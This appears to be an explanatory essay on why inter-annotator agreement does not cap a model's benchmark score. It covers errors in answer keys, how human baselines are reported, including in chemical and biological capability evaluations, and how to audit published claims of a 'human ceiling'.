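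The belief that human agreement is a ceiling affects how researchers spend money. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) gives the example of tests that compare language systems with human judgments of how related two words are. When systems reached the level of agreement between annotators, the makers of a later benchmark, SimLex-999, treated the older tests as exhausted and collected new annotations. If agreement isn't a ceiling, the older tests could still have separated good systems from better ones.

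### Two annotators and a perfect model

Suppose two annotators answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 90% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. Their answers match when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If two annotators are each right 90% of the time, a model that is always right agrees with each of them 90% of the time. The annotators agree with each other less often, because a mistake by either one can make them disagree.

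An imperfect model that is right with probability *m*, and whose mistakes are also independent, matches an annotator with probability 0.9*m* + 0.1(1 − *m*), or 0.1 + 0.8*m*.

| Model's accuracy | Agreement with either annotator |
|---:|---:|
| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 100% | 90% |

The model agrees with each annotator more than the annotators' 82% agreement with each other once its accuracy passes 90%. More generally, if two annotators are equally accurate and better than chance, and all mistakes are independent, a model agrees with them more than they agree with each other exactly when it is more accurate than they are. Human agreement still doesn't limit the model's score after correcting for chance. If yes and no are equally common, alpha is about 0.64 for the two annotators and 0.80 for an annotator and the perfect model.

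Questions without a correct answer work similarly. If 70% of people find a joke offensive, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always answers "offensive" agrees with 70% of people. Richie and colleagues point out that the two sets of answers could also come from one person on different days, so people's consistency with themselves isn't a ceiling either.

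### When annotators share their mistakes

Agreement can also be higher than accuracy. Suppose both annotators give the same wrong answer to 30 of 200 yes-or-no questions, and each gets three other questions wrong, with no overlap. They agree on 194 questions (97%), but each is right on only 167 (83.5%).

A perfect model matches each annotator on 83.5% of the questions, so it would look worse than a person if the standard were the annotators' 97% agreement with each other. A model that shared the annotators' misconception but never slipped would score higher, matching each of them on 197 questions (98.5%), although its true accuracy is only 85%. So even here, agreement between the annotators isn't a ceiling on a model's score.

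### Evidence from real systems

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, tried to find the origin of the claim that human agreement limits what a model can score. Neither they nor a professional literature search service found a source that established it, and none of the papers that stated it cited one.

The statements they quote make two different claims. One is that agreement is an upper bound on "the accuracy of any classifier", which the calculation above refutes. The other, from Resnik and Lin, is that agreement limits "our ability to measure automated performance". That is easier to defend, because labels that people can't reproduce are a poor way to tell two good models apart.

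From an initial set of about 100 papers, the search found six that reported a total of 20 systems scoring above the annotators' agreement. Their tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting deception in recordings of trials. Median agreement for these systems was 0.75, and their median score was 0.836. Systems that scored below the annotators' agreement had a similar median agreement (0.765) but a median score of 0.587.

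Six papers can't show how often systems pass human agreement, because the search was for cases where they did. Boguslav and Cohen argue that these cases aren't noise, since system scores rise with agreement across them (rank correlation 0.81). This argument is weak because selecting only the pairs in which one number exceeds the other creates a correlation even between unrelated numbers. Their best evidence is a 2015 competition on extracting timelines from medical records. Many systems equalled or beat the agreement between annotators, and a few beat the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator who settled the final labels.

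The more recent *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compares language models with human coders across 14 studies. In the seven studies where the coders agreed least, alpha among them averaged 0.28. Every model except the oldest had a higher alpha against the coders, between 0.29 and 0.44. In the other seven studies, the coders averaged 0.61 and the same models ranged from 0.47 to 0.64.

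### Simulations of when a model comes out ahead

Richie and colleagues used simulations to find when a model's score exceeds the agreement between human annotators. In the simplest version, each item is a number *x* drawn from a normal distribution, and an annotator answers yes with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). An item with *x* = 2 therefore gets a yes 88% of the time, and one with *x* = 0 half the time. Two simulated annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. The researchers then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the training labels.

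Across 100 repetitions, kappa averaged about 0.35 between the model and the annotators, but 0.16 between the annotators. The model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other because it always gave the more likely answer, while they sometimes gave the less likely one.

The researchers then tested 54 combinations of more realistic conditions. They varied how consistently the annotators answered, how much the two differed in their readiness to say yes, and how far they relied on information hidden from the model. In half the combinations, they also made the model's answers partly random. The model still came out ahead in 46 of the 54. All eight exceptions involved hidden information, and seven also involved partly random model answers. Differences between the annotators helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators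 were to each other.

The researchers chose the simulated conditions and set the amounts of hidden information to make both outcomes occur, so the 46 out of 54 does not estimate how often real models exceed human agreement. The simulations do explain why human agreement once looked like a ceiling. Older models lacked much of the information that people use, so they usually scored below human agreement.

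### What agreement reveals about the annotators

Agreement does limit how accurate the annotators themselves can be. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove a bound for tasks in which nobody knows the correct answers. Let p<sub>ij</sub> be the share of items on which annotators *i* and *j* agree, with p<sub>ii</sub> = 1 because everyone agrees with themselves. For *K* annotators,

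average accuracy ≤ √[(1/K²) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>ij</sub>].

The theorem assumes that when one annotator is right about an item, any other annotator is at least as likely as usual to be right about it. The probability that two annotators are both right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so their agreement rate is also at least that product. Averaging over all pairs gives the formula.

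For the two annotators who agree on 82% of the questions, the bound is

√[(1 + 1 + 0.82 + 0.82)/4] = √0.91 = 95.4%.

Their true accuracy is 90%, so the bound is correct but loose, mainly because it includes each person's perfect agreement with themselves. Xu and colleagues also offer an approximation that leaves out those terms and gives √0.82, or 90.6%. This is closer to the true accuracy but isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound. If one annotator is always right and the other is right on 82% of the questions, they agree on 82% of the questions, but their average accuracy is 91%, which is above the approximation.

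With only two annotators, counting at least one mistake per disagreement, as in the 200-question example, gives a tighter limit than the theorem. Their average accuracy can be at most 91%, however their mistakes are related. If average agreement stayed at 82%, the theorem would give a limit below 91% only with 23 or more annotators.

Xu and colleagues combine their upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy with a lower bound on the model's. They prove that the model's true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the annotators' combined labels, provided that when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. If that agreement is above the annotators' upper bound, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator.

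For SNLI, a benchmark that tests whether one sentence follows from another, this method gave an upper bound of 90.4% for the average annotator. SemBERT, a 2020 model, matched 91.9% of the combined labels.

The condition on the model is the weakest, because a model trained on labels from similar people can learn their shared mistakes, as happened with the model that chose the annotators' wrong answer on all 30 misleading questions. Xu and colleagues' assumptions held when they tested them on pictures of coloured shapes, where annotators named the most common colour or shape. But people are less likely to share a misconception about counting shapes than about the meaning of a sentence. The researchers recommend collecting a small set of known correct answers for each new task, which would expose any shared mistakes.

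### When human agreement is a ceiling

Human agreement can limit a model's score when the score measures how well the model matches one particular person. Suppose a benchmark asks models to predict a film critic's verdicts, and a colleague who knows the critic well predicts 75% of them correctly. If the rest depend on moods and memories that can't be inferred from the films or the critic's earlier reviews, no predictor can be expected to score above 75%.

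This works only because the colleague uses the available information as well as possible. A model trained on thousands of the critic's old reviews might use information that the colleague doesn't have and score above 75%. Likewise, the 77% human agreement on TASTE is not a proven ceiling, because nobody has shown that the researchers predicted one another's preferences as well as possible.

Some researchers still claim that human agreement generally limits what a model can score. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and AI models judged what had become of research questions in astronomy. The paper reports a kappa of 0.17 between human readers and states that this "caps everything". Yet every model in the study agreed with the expert reader more than the human readers agreed with each other. One annotator had a kappa of 0.17 or less with every other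 rater, human or machine, so the low figure may reflect how that person understood the labels. The paper still gives sound advice, which is to simplify the labels and require a minimum level of human agreement before using them to score any judge.

### RideWay's 23 pairs

The "human-human ceiling" of 78.3% in *RideWay* comes from annotators agreeing on 18 of 23 comparisons. With so few comparisons, a 95% interval runs from about 58% to 90%. In each comparison, the two agent runs differed only in their number of tool calls, which are requests to software such as a map search. The annotators agreed on every one of 17 other comparisons, where the runs also differed in how many messages the agent sent to the user.

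If the two annotators were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, agreement of 78.3% would imply that each was right about 88% of the time. A perfect measure of efficiency would then match either of them on about 88% of the comparisons. (The annotators could also declare a tie, so this is only approximate.)

The benchmark's makers are right that their automatic measure does poorly on these runs, even though 78.3% isn't a ceiling. The measure did little better than chance at matching either annotator. It always ranks the run with fewer tool calls higher, but extra calls sometimes check something the user needs.

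*TripScore* (2025), a paper on rating travel plans, uses the same conversion to adjust a model's score. If there are *K* possible labels and mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones, two annotators with accuracy *r* agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)²/(K − 1).

With three labels, the annotators' agreement of 71.7% implies an accuracy of 83.9%. The model agreed with the annotators 60.3% of the time, which implies an accuracy of 68.9% under the same assumptions. As a check, the researchers predicted how often three annotators would all agree, and the prediction was close to the observed 59.0%.

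This check can't distinguish the correct answer from a belief that the annotators share, so the 68.9% is best understood as the model's agreement with the annotators' collective beliefs.

### One rater or the average of several

A model can agree with the average of several people more closely than any two of them agree with each other, because averaging cancels out individual quirks. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports the scores that 80 trained raters gave to 140 speech samples from language learners. Two raters' scores correlated at 0.39 on average. One rater's scores correlated with the average of all the raters at about 0.6, and the highest correlation a system could expect with that average was 0.99. A system that correlated with the average at 0.80 would be far above both human figures and still have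 room to improve.

*SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on the quality of scientific figures, reports that its AI system was within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two people were within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. The paper warns that these percentages measure different things and don't support a claim of superhuman performance.

In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had language models translate English sentences into another language and back. Three AI judges and three professional linguists then rated 300 of the results from 1 to 5 for how much of the original meaning they preserved. Alpha was 0.82 among the AI judges and 0.69 among the linguists.

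| Ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---:|
| Two AI judges | 0.83 |
| Two linguists | 0.71 |
| One AI judge and one linguist | 0.65 |
| Average of the judges and average of the linguists | 0.78 |

Burkert and colleagues observe that 0.78 is at least as high as the agreement between individual linguists. However, averaging alone accounts for nearly all of the rise from 0.65 to 0.78, since the first three correlations in the table predict about 0.77 for the averages.

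A fairer comparison would use a second panel of three linguists. By the formula from the PainterBench example, the two panels' average ratings would correlate at about 3 × 0.71/(1 + 2 × 0.71), or 0.88. A single additional linguist's ratings would correlate with the first panel's average at about 0.79, so the panel of three AI judges agrees with the linguists about as well as one more linguist would. That is still useful for a benchmark covering dozens of models in 29 languages, and the AI panel's ratings were only 0.21 points lower than the linguists' on average.

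*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) compares an AI judge of images with human labellers. Four people labelled 168 images, and each person's labels correlated with the average of the other three at between 0.59 and 0.66. The judge's labels correlated with the average of all four at 0.70. A fifth person like the others could be expected to reach about 0.64, because an average of four is slightly less noisy than an average of three. The judge's lead is small enough to be chance, but the result supports the paper's conclusion that replacing the judge with another person wouldn't make the measurements more reliable.

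### The limit set by the answer key

Errors in the answer key limit what an honest solver can score. If the key is wrong on six of 200 questions, someone who answers every question correctly scores 97%.

A system that scores 99% has matched the key on 198 of the 200 questions. At most 194 of the key's answers are correct, so the system must have answered at least four of the six faulty questions wrongly. It may have been trained on the key or on other labels with the same errors, or it may have reproduced a misconception held by the people who wrote the key. It may also have matched the errors by chance, which is more likely on a yes-or-no test because any wrong answer to a faulty question matches the key. A system can still score 100%, but only by reproducing every error in the key.

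When annotators' labels serve as the answer key, their accuracy determines the limit on a model's score. In the yes-or-no example, a perfect model scores 90% against one annotator's labels. If annotators' mistakes are independent, it scores 97.2% against the majority vote of three such annotators, and more annotators would raise the limit further. Both scores are higher than the 82% rate at which two annotators agree.

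Researchers can estimate the limit by checking a sample of the answer key. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, separates clips on which two sources of labels agreed from clips on which they conflicted. A listener checked 197 clips and found the labels 99.3% accurate where the sources agreed and 93.5% accurate where they conflicted. Weighting these figures by each group's share of the test gives an overall accuracy of 97.1%. The best model scored 86.1%, so label errors were not yet limiting its score. The estimate depends on one listener, who made three mistakes that the researchers later corrected.

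Researchers can test whether a high score comes from learned errors by correcting the answer key and marking the same answers again. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) explains the reasoning for a task in which systems choose the dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence. A system that had memorised the old labels would have repeated them, so its accuracy should fall on the items whose labels changed. A fall doesn't prove memorisation, because a system that shared the original annotators' misconception would also lose marks.

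### Audits of published answer keys

Some well-known answer keys have error rates far above 3%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong in a benchmark where models sort scanned documents into categories such as letters and invoices. A model that was always right would therefore score about 89.5%. If the test set has the same error rate as the whole collection, a model that scores 98.8% must reproduce nearly nine tenths of the wrong labels. The audit also found duplicate documents and identification codes in the data. Removing either lowered measured accuracy, which suggests that models had used them as shortcuts.

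Reference answers to difficult questions are especially prone to errors because few people can check them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A physicist who was always right would score about 84% on those 99. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. A question on metal fatigue required the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumed ten million, so an answer based on one million, which is equally standard, would be marked wrong.

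Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts checked each question and answer, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and a team of internal experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions concerned the wording of a question or the explanation of its answer, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answer keys.

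Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer was faulty. This supports the revisions, but it isn't independent evidence, because the experts could see answers and repairs that AI models had proposed. That may have drawn some revisions towards answers that models tend to give. Clearer wording would also raise scores even where the original answer was correct.

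Benchmark makers can raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys by keeping only the questions that models fail. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and a model gives the truly correct answer to 90% of the questions. It fails 97 of the 970 questions with correct keys and is also marked wrong on at least 27 of the other 30. If the makers keep only these failures, more than a fifth of the questions in the new benchmark have a wrong key.

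*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models often misclassify. The estimate relies partly on a single annotator, who missed 29% of the wrong labels in a small set with known answers. Correcting for this raises the estimate to 44%.

### Telling a model apart from a group of annotators

An equivalence test checks whether a model is similar enough to the annotators to replace one of them without making an important difference. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced the people in a group one at a time with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and recomputed Krippendorff's alpha each time. They resampled the items to see how much alpha varied, then tested whether the average change was smaller than a chosen margin. They based the margin on the difference in alpha between two groups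 of people who had labelled the same items.

| | Film ratings | Truth of political statements |
|---|---:|---:|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random answers | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| *p*-value for equivalence | 0.004 | 0.155 |

The model passed the equivalence test on film ratings and failed it on political statements, although alpha hardly changed in either case. The failure means only that the researchers could not establish equivalence; it does not show that there was a difference. Even a pass on the political statements would have been weak evidence that the model resembled a person, because random answers changed alpha by only 0.008, about a quarter of the margin. People in that group barely agreed with each other, and He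 and colleagues show that the effect of replacing one person shrinks in proportion to the size of the group.

The *p*-values also need caution because the test treats every resample as a new observation. A researcher can therefore lower them by drawing more resamples, without collecting any more labels. On the film ratings, the *p*-values tended to fall as the number of resamples rose.

Equivalence is also different from accuracy. Suppose three annotators are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes, so every pair agrees on 82%. If a perfect model replaces one of them, it agrees with each of the other two on 90%, and average agreement in the group rises to about 87%. The model would fail an equivalence test with a margin of less than five points, because its accuracy raises agreement by more than the margin.

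## Reporting a human baseline and checking a published one

Only the people who ran a study know the details that determine whether its human score is a fair comparison for a model. The table below lists the minimum they should publish, with the details for the 200-question example and the wrong conclusion readers may draw if each one is missing.

| Entry | In the 200-question example | Wrong conclusion if it is missing |
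|---|---|---|
| People and recruitment | Two economics doctoral students, whom a colleague asked by email | The score applies to adults, or to experts, in general |
| Pay | None | A low score shows a lack of ability, when it may show a lack of effort |
| Instructions | Full text, plus the practice items | Newcomers would agree as closely, when training may have supplied unwritten rules |
| Tools and time | No web or chatbots, supervised, three hours | The people and the model worked under the same conditions |
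| Items answered | All 200 | A score on an easy selection applies to the whole benchmark |
| Overlap | Both people answered all 200 | Alpha describes every item, when only a few had two answers |
| What the researchers coded | The option chosen, A to D, without order | Alpha measures correctness, or a low alpha for right-or-wrong marks shows poor work |
| Alpha and its interval | 0.96 (0.93 to 0.99) | An alpha from 20 items is as precise as one from 200 |
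| Raw agreement | 194 of 200 (97%) | A mediocre alpha means that people often disagreed |
| Category counts | 100 answers for each option | High raw agreement shows that people can find rare cases |
| Accuracy | 98% and 95%, average 96.5% | People who agree must be right |
| Exclusions | Nobody left or was removed | The score covers everyone who started |
| Adjudication | None before computing alpha | Agreement after a discussion was independent agreement |

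Researchers have to record the first four entries during the study, because nobody can work them out from the answers later. Anyone with a file of each person's original answers can recompute most of the others, which is a good reason to publish the file. If the questions are confidential, the file can identify them by number.

Readers can also check a published alpha by recomputing it from raw agreement and the category counts, provided there were two annotators, unordered options and no missing answers. A mismatch may mean that the researchers left their software on the wrong setting.

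### A standard for chemical and biological tests

AI developers test whether their models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and publish the results in model reports when they release the models. The human score matters because developers may treat a model scoring below experts as evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. If the experts didn't try hard, their score will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. If some of them secretly used a chatbot, their score may be too high and a dangerous model could look safe.

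*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria for these reports, which its makers revised after consulting 23 outside experts. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion fully and half a point for meeting its stated minimum. Three criteria concern the human baseline:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Their number and qualifications, including the exact field of any experts | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias, such as taking everyone from one research group |
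| Results | A suitable summary, such as the mean | A measure of uncertainty, a reason for choosing that summary, and any differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | The time allowed and the resources available | How the developer motivated people, the time they spent on a typical question, and any problems during the test |

A developer without a human baseline must explain why one was not feasible or would not have been informative. The report must also include another point of comparison, such as score thresholds set by a panel of experts.

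The standard includes an invented example of good reporting. In it, 15 experts with doctorates average 62% (95% interval 51.7% to 72.3%). They have eight hours and can use the internet but not AI tools. They earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score, and spend an average of 7.5 minutes on each question. The example also discloses that 13 of the 15 work in the United States and that one person received an extra hour after a technical fault.

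All of this has to appear in the model report itself. The report gets no credit for a human score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

Krippendorff's alpha appears under a different criterion, which applies when people grade written answers. The developer must state whether the graders agreed closely, and for full credit must give a figure such as alpha. The three baseline criteria don't require a measure of agreement among test-takers, which is reasonable when a sound answer key exists. Researchers who publish alpha for their test-takers should still report the overlap, the coding and the category counts from the longer list above.

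STREAM grades how completely developers report a human baseline, not how good the baseline is. A weak baseline, such as one from two of the developer's friends tested for ten minutes, could get full credit if the report described it completely, and readers could then use that description to reject it.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which came out before the standard did. For 16 of the 23 criteria compared, at least one report met the criterion at least partly for some test, and for eight of those, at least one met it fully. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and describing in full how the developer had prompted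 and equipped the model.

The reports met fewer criteria for individual tests than these totals suggest. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

The Gemini report showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models, but it didn't compare the model with people, so readers couldn't tell whether it was as good as an expert. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

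One of those six comparisons is unfair to the experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks people to find problems in laboratory procedures, the experts had to select every correct statement, while Gemini had to choose a single answer. Reed and colleagues note this difference beside their chart. It appears to affect scores substantially, since OpenAI's o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on the single-answer version but 44% and 35%, respectively, on the harder one. The experts would probably also have scored higher on the single-answer version, so the comparison makes Gemini look better than it should. A reader who saw only "expert baseline" beside the bar would miss this, which is why the standard includes reporting differences between the two tests.

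Two analysts independently graded most of the tests, but only one made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. All three authors then settled the disagreements, mostly by consensus, and invited the companies to object. The three had also helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that reasonable readers could grade some items differently. Their results cover reports from one spring, and they have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

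### Two surveys of language research

Two surveys from 2026 show how often language-technology papers report these details about human annotation. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), five people read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long texts written by AI models. They checked each paper for 20 details and counted a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it. The median paper reported seven of the 20, and none reported all of them.

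| Detail reported | Kunilovskaya and colleagues, tasks from 2022–2025 | Mei and colleagues, papers from 2024–2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Source of the annotators | 92% | 35% |
| Number of annotators | 68% | 77% |
| Number of items | 85% | 85% |
| Instructions | 40% | 52% |
| Pay | 63% | 29% |
| Agreement | 42% | 46% |
| How researchers settled disagreements | 24% | 30% |
| Filtering of the answers | 24% | 6% |

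Some of the gaps between the columns exist because the two surveys used different definitions. Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted any description of the annotators' source, such as "students", while Mei and colleagues looked for the platform or channel used to recruit them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also treated annotation by a paper's own authors as unpaid work, and counted that as information about pay. They were stricter about instructions, requiring enough detail for someone to repeat the task.

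The 42% figure for agreement is calculated from the survey's counts. In the survey's published breakdown, 48.3% of the entries for 2022–2025 are "not reported", but a task with two agreement measures has two entries. When each task is counted once, 1,103 of 1,901 tasks (58%) had no agreement measure. Some of these had only one annotator, so there was no agreement to report.

In the survey by Mei and colleagues, 46% of papers gave an agreement figure, but only 17% said how many items it was based on. About 10% gave a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval for the human results, and none used a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample a study needs.

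Neither survey is mainly about human baselines, since in most of the papers people built datasets or judged model output. Kunilovskaya and colleagues classified about 305 of the tasks in their survey (11%) as measuring human performance. Papers reported details such as training and agreement more often for these tasks than for evaluations of model output, but less often than for dataset creation. The survey's instructions describe such tasks as providing "the human upper-bound", which repeats the confusion between a human score and a limit on models.

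### How well the surveys' own annotators agreed

To test the language model, Kunilovskaya and colleagues had people independently annotate 72 tasks from 41 papers and then settle their disagreements. Before adjudication, raw agreement was 79.2% and alpha was 0.585. Both are averages over 25 kinds of detail, and alpha varied widely among them. It was 0.82 for the agreement measure a paper used, but 0.33 for whether its instructions were sufficient and 0.19 for whether the researchers had filtered the answers. The agreement row in the table above is therefore more dependable than the rows for instructions and filtering.

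One of the 25 alphas shows why a report should include category counts. No paper gave its annotators' political orientation, so everyone who checked the papers for it answered "no" every time. The survey counts this as an alpha of 1, although alpha is undefined when every answer is the same. Leaving it out lowers the average alpha from 0.585 to 0.568.

For the annotators' country of origin, raw agreement was 88.7% but alpha was −0.052. The survey attributes the negative value to the rarity of "yes" answers and advises readers not to treat it as real disagreement. But with 71 tasks, these figures are possible only if both annotators marked "no" on 63 tasks and disagreed on the other eight. They never agreed that a paper gave this information, so every "yes" in the final labels had to come from adjudication.

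The language model matched the adjudicated labels 79.9% of the time, slightly more often than people matched each other, but adjudicated labels are easier to match because they contain fewer slips. Against individual people's labels before adjudication, the model's raw agreement was 74.8%, lower than the raw agreement between people, and its alpha was 0.602, slightly higher than the alpha between people. The model agreed with people about as well as another person would have, which is good enough for broad trends but not for judging a single paper.

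Mei and colleagues measured agreement on only five papers, and most of the other papers had a single reader, although one of the lead authors checked 105 of them. Their paper also gives two conflicting sets of agreement figures, and readers can't tell which is right. The methods section reports 81% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 on yes-or-no questions, and a kappa of about 0.5 on multiple-choice questions. A short description of the study, offered as a model for other researchers, reports 73% and 0.54 on yes-or-no questions, and a kappa of 0.25 to 0.3 on multiple-choice questions.

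Checklists may not be enough to fix such problems. Since 2022, major language-technology conferences have asked authors to complete a checklist that covers annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting was already improving before then and improved more slowly afterwards, with no clear jump when the checklist was introduced. Other changes in the same years could have hidden an effect. Mei and colleagues note that authors fill in such checklists themselves and reviewers rarely check the answers, so readers often have to check them.

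### Auditing a published claim

Suppose a paper contains this invented sentence: "Two volunteers answered 50 of 500 questions; alpha was 0.98, so the human ceiling is 97%."

| Part of the claim | Verdict | What is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Two volunteers" | Accept for these two people | More data needed to describe anyone else: who they were, how they came to take part, and how many others dropped out |
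| "answered 50 of 500 questions" | Accept | More data needed to describe the other 450: how the researchers chose the 50 |
| "alpha was 0.98" | Accept provisionally as close agreement | What the researchers coded, the interval, and evidence that the volunteers worked independently |
| "97%" | Needs more data | What the number measures |
| "so" | Does not follow | Agreement does not determine accuracy |
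| "the human ceiling" | Does not follow | Neither a human score nor human agreement sets a general limit for models |

If the volunteers chose among unordered options, an alpha of 0.98 means they disagreed on exactly one question, because alpha would be 1 with no disagreements and at most 0.96 with two. A single disagreement also lowers alpha more when fewer questions have two answers, so at least 41 of the 50 questions must have been answered by both volunteers.

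The volunteers must also have chosen at least five different options, because with four, one disagreement in 50 gives an alpha of at most 0.97. If the benchmark has four-option questions, the researchers have made a mistake or used a different version of alpha. For example, software that treats A to D as the numbers 1 to 4 would give 0.98 if the volunteers had disagreed twice, each time between neighbouring letters.

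Suppose the questions have five equally common options and both volunteers answered all 50. They agreed on 49, or 98%. An exact 95% interval for that rate is about 89% to almost 100%, which corresponds to an alpha between about 0.87 and 1. The exact interval is safer than a bootstrap interval, which is unreliable so close to perfect agreement.

The 97% could be the volunteers' average score, but not their raw agreement, which is 98%. If 97 of their 100 answers matched the key, both volunteers were right on 48 questions, both were wrong on one, and only one of them was right on the last. Their scores would then be 98% and 96%, so one of them would have scored above the 97% given as the ceiling. The researchers can't confirm these scores from alpha, but they could do so in a few minutes by marking the answers.

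A score on 50 questions is also weak evidence about all 500. Suppose both volunteers would fail the same 25 of the 500. About a quarter of the time, a random sample of 50 would include at most one of these, making a shared failure rate of 5% look like 2% or less. This calculation assumes a random sample, so it doesn't apply if the volunteers chose their own questions or the researchers used the first 50 in the file.

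On the published sentence alone, the most a reader can conclude is that two volunteers gave the same answers to nearly all of the questions they shared. If the study's records confirm the scores, a random choice of questions and independent work, the researchers could write:

"Two unpaid volunteers, both graduate students at one university, independently answered the same 50 questions, which we drew at random from the benchmark's 500. They scored 98% and 96%, and chose the same option on 49 questions (alpha 0.98, 95% interval about 0.87 to 1). We have not estimated how other people would score or the highest score a model could reach."
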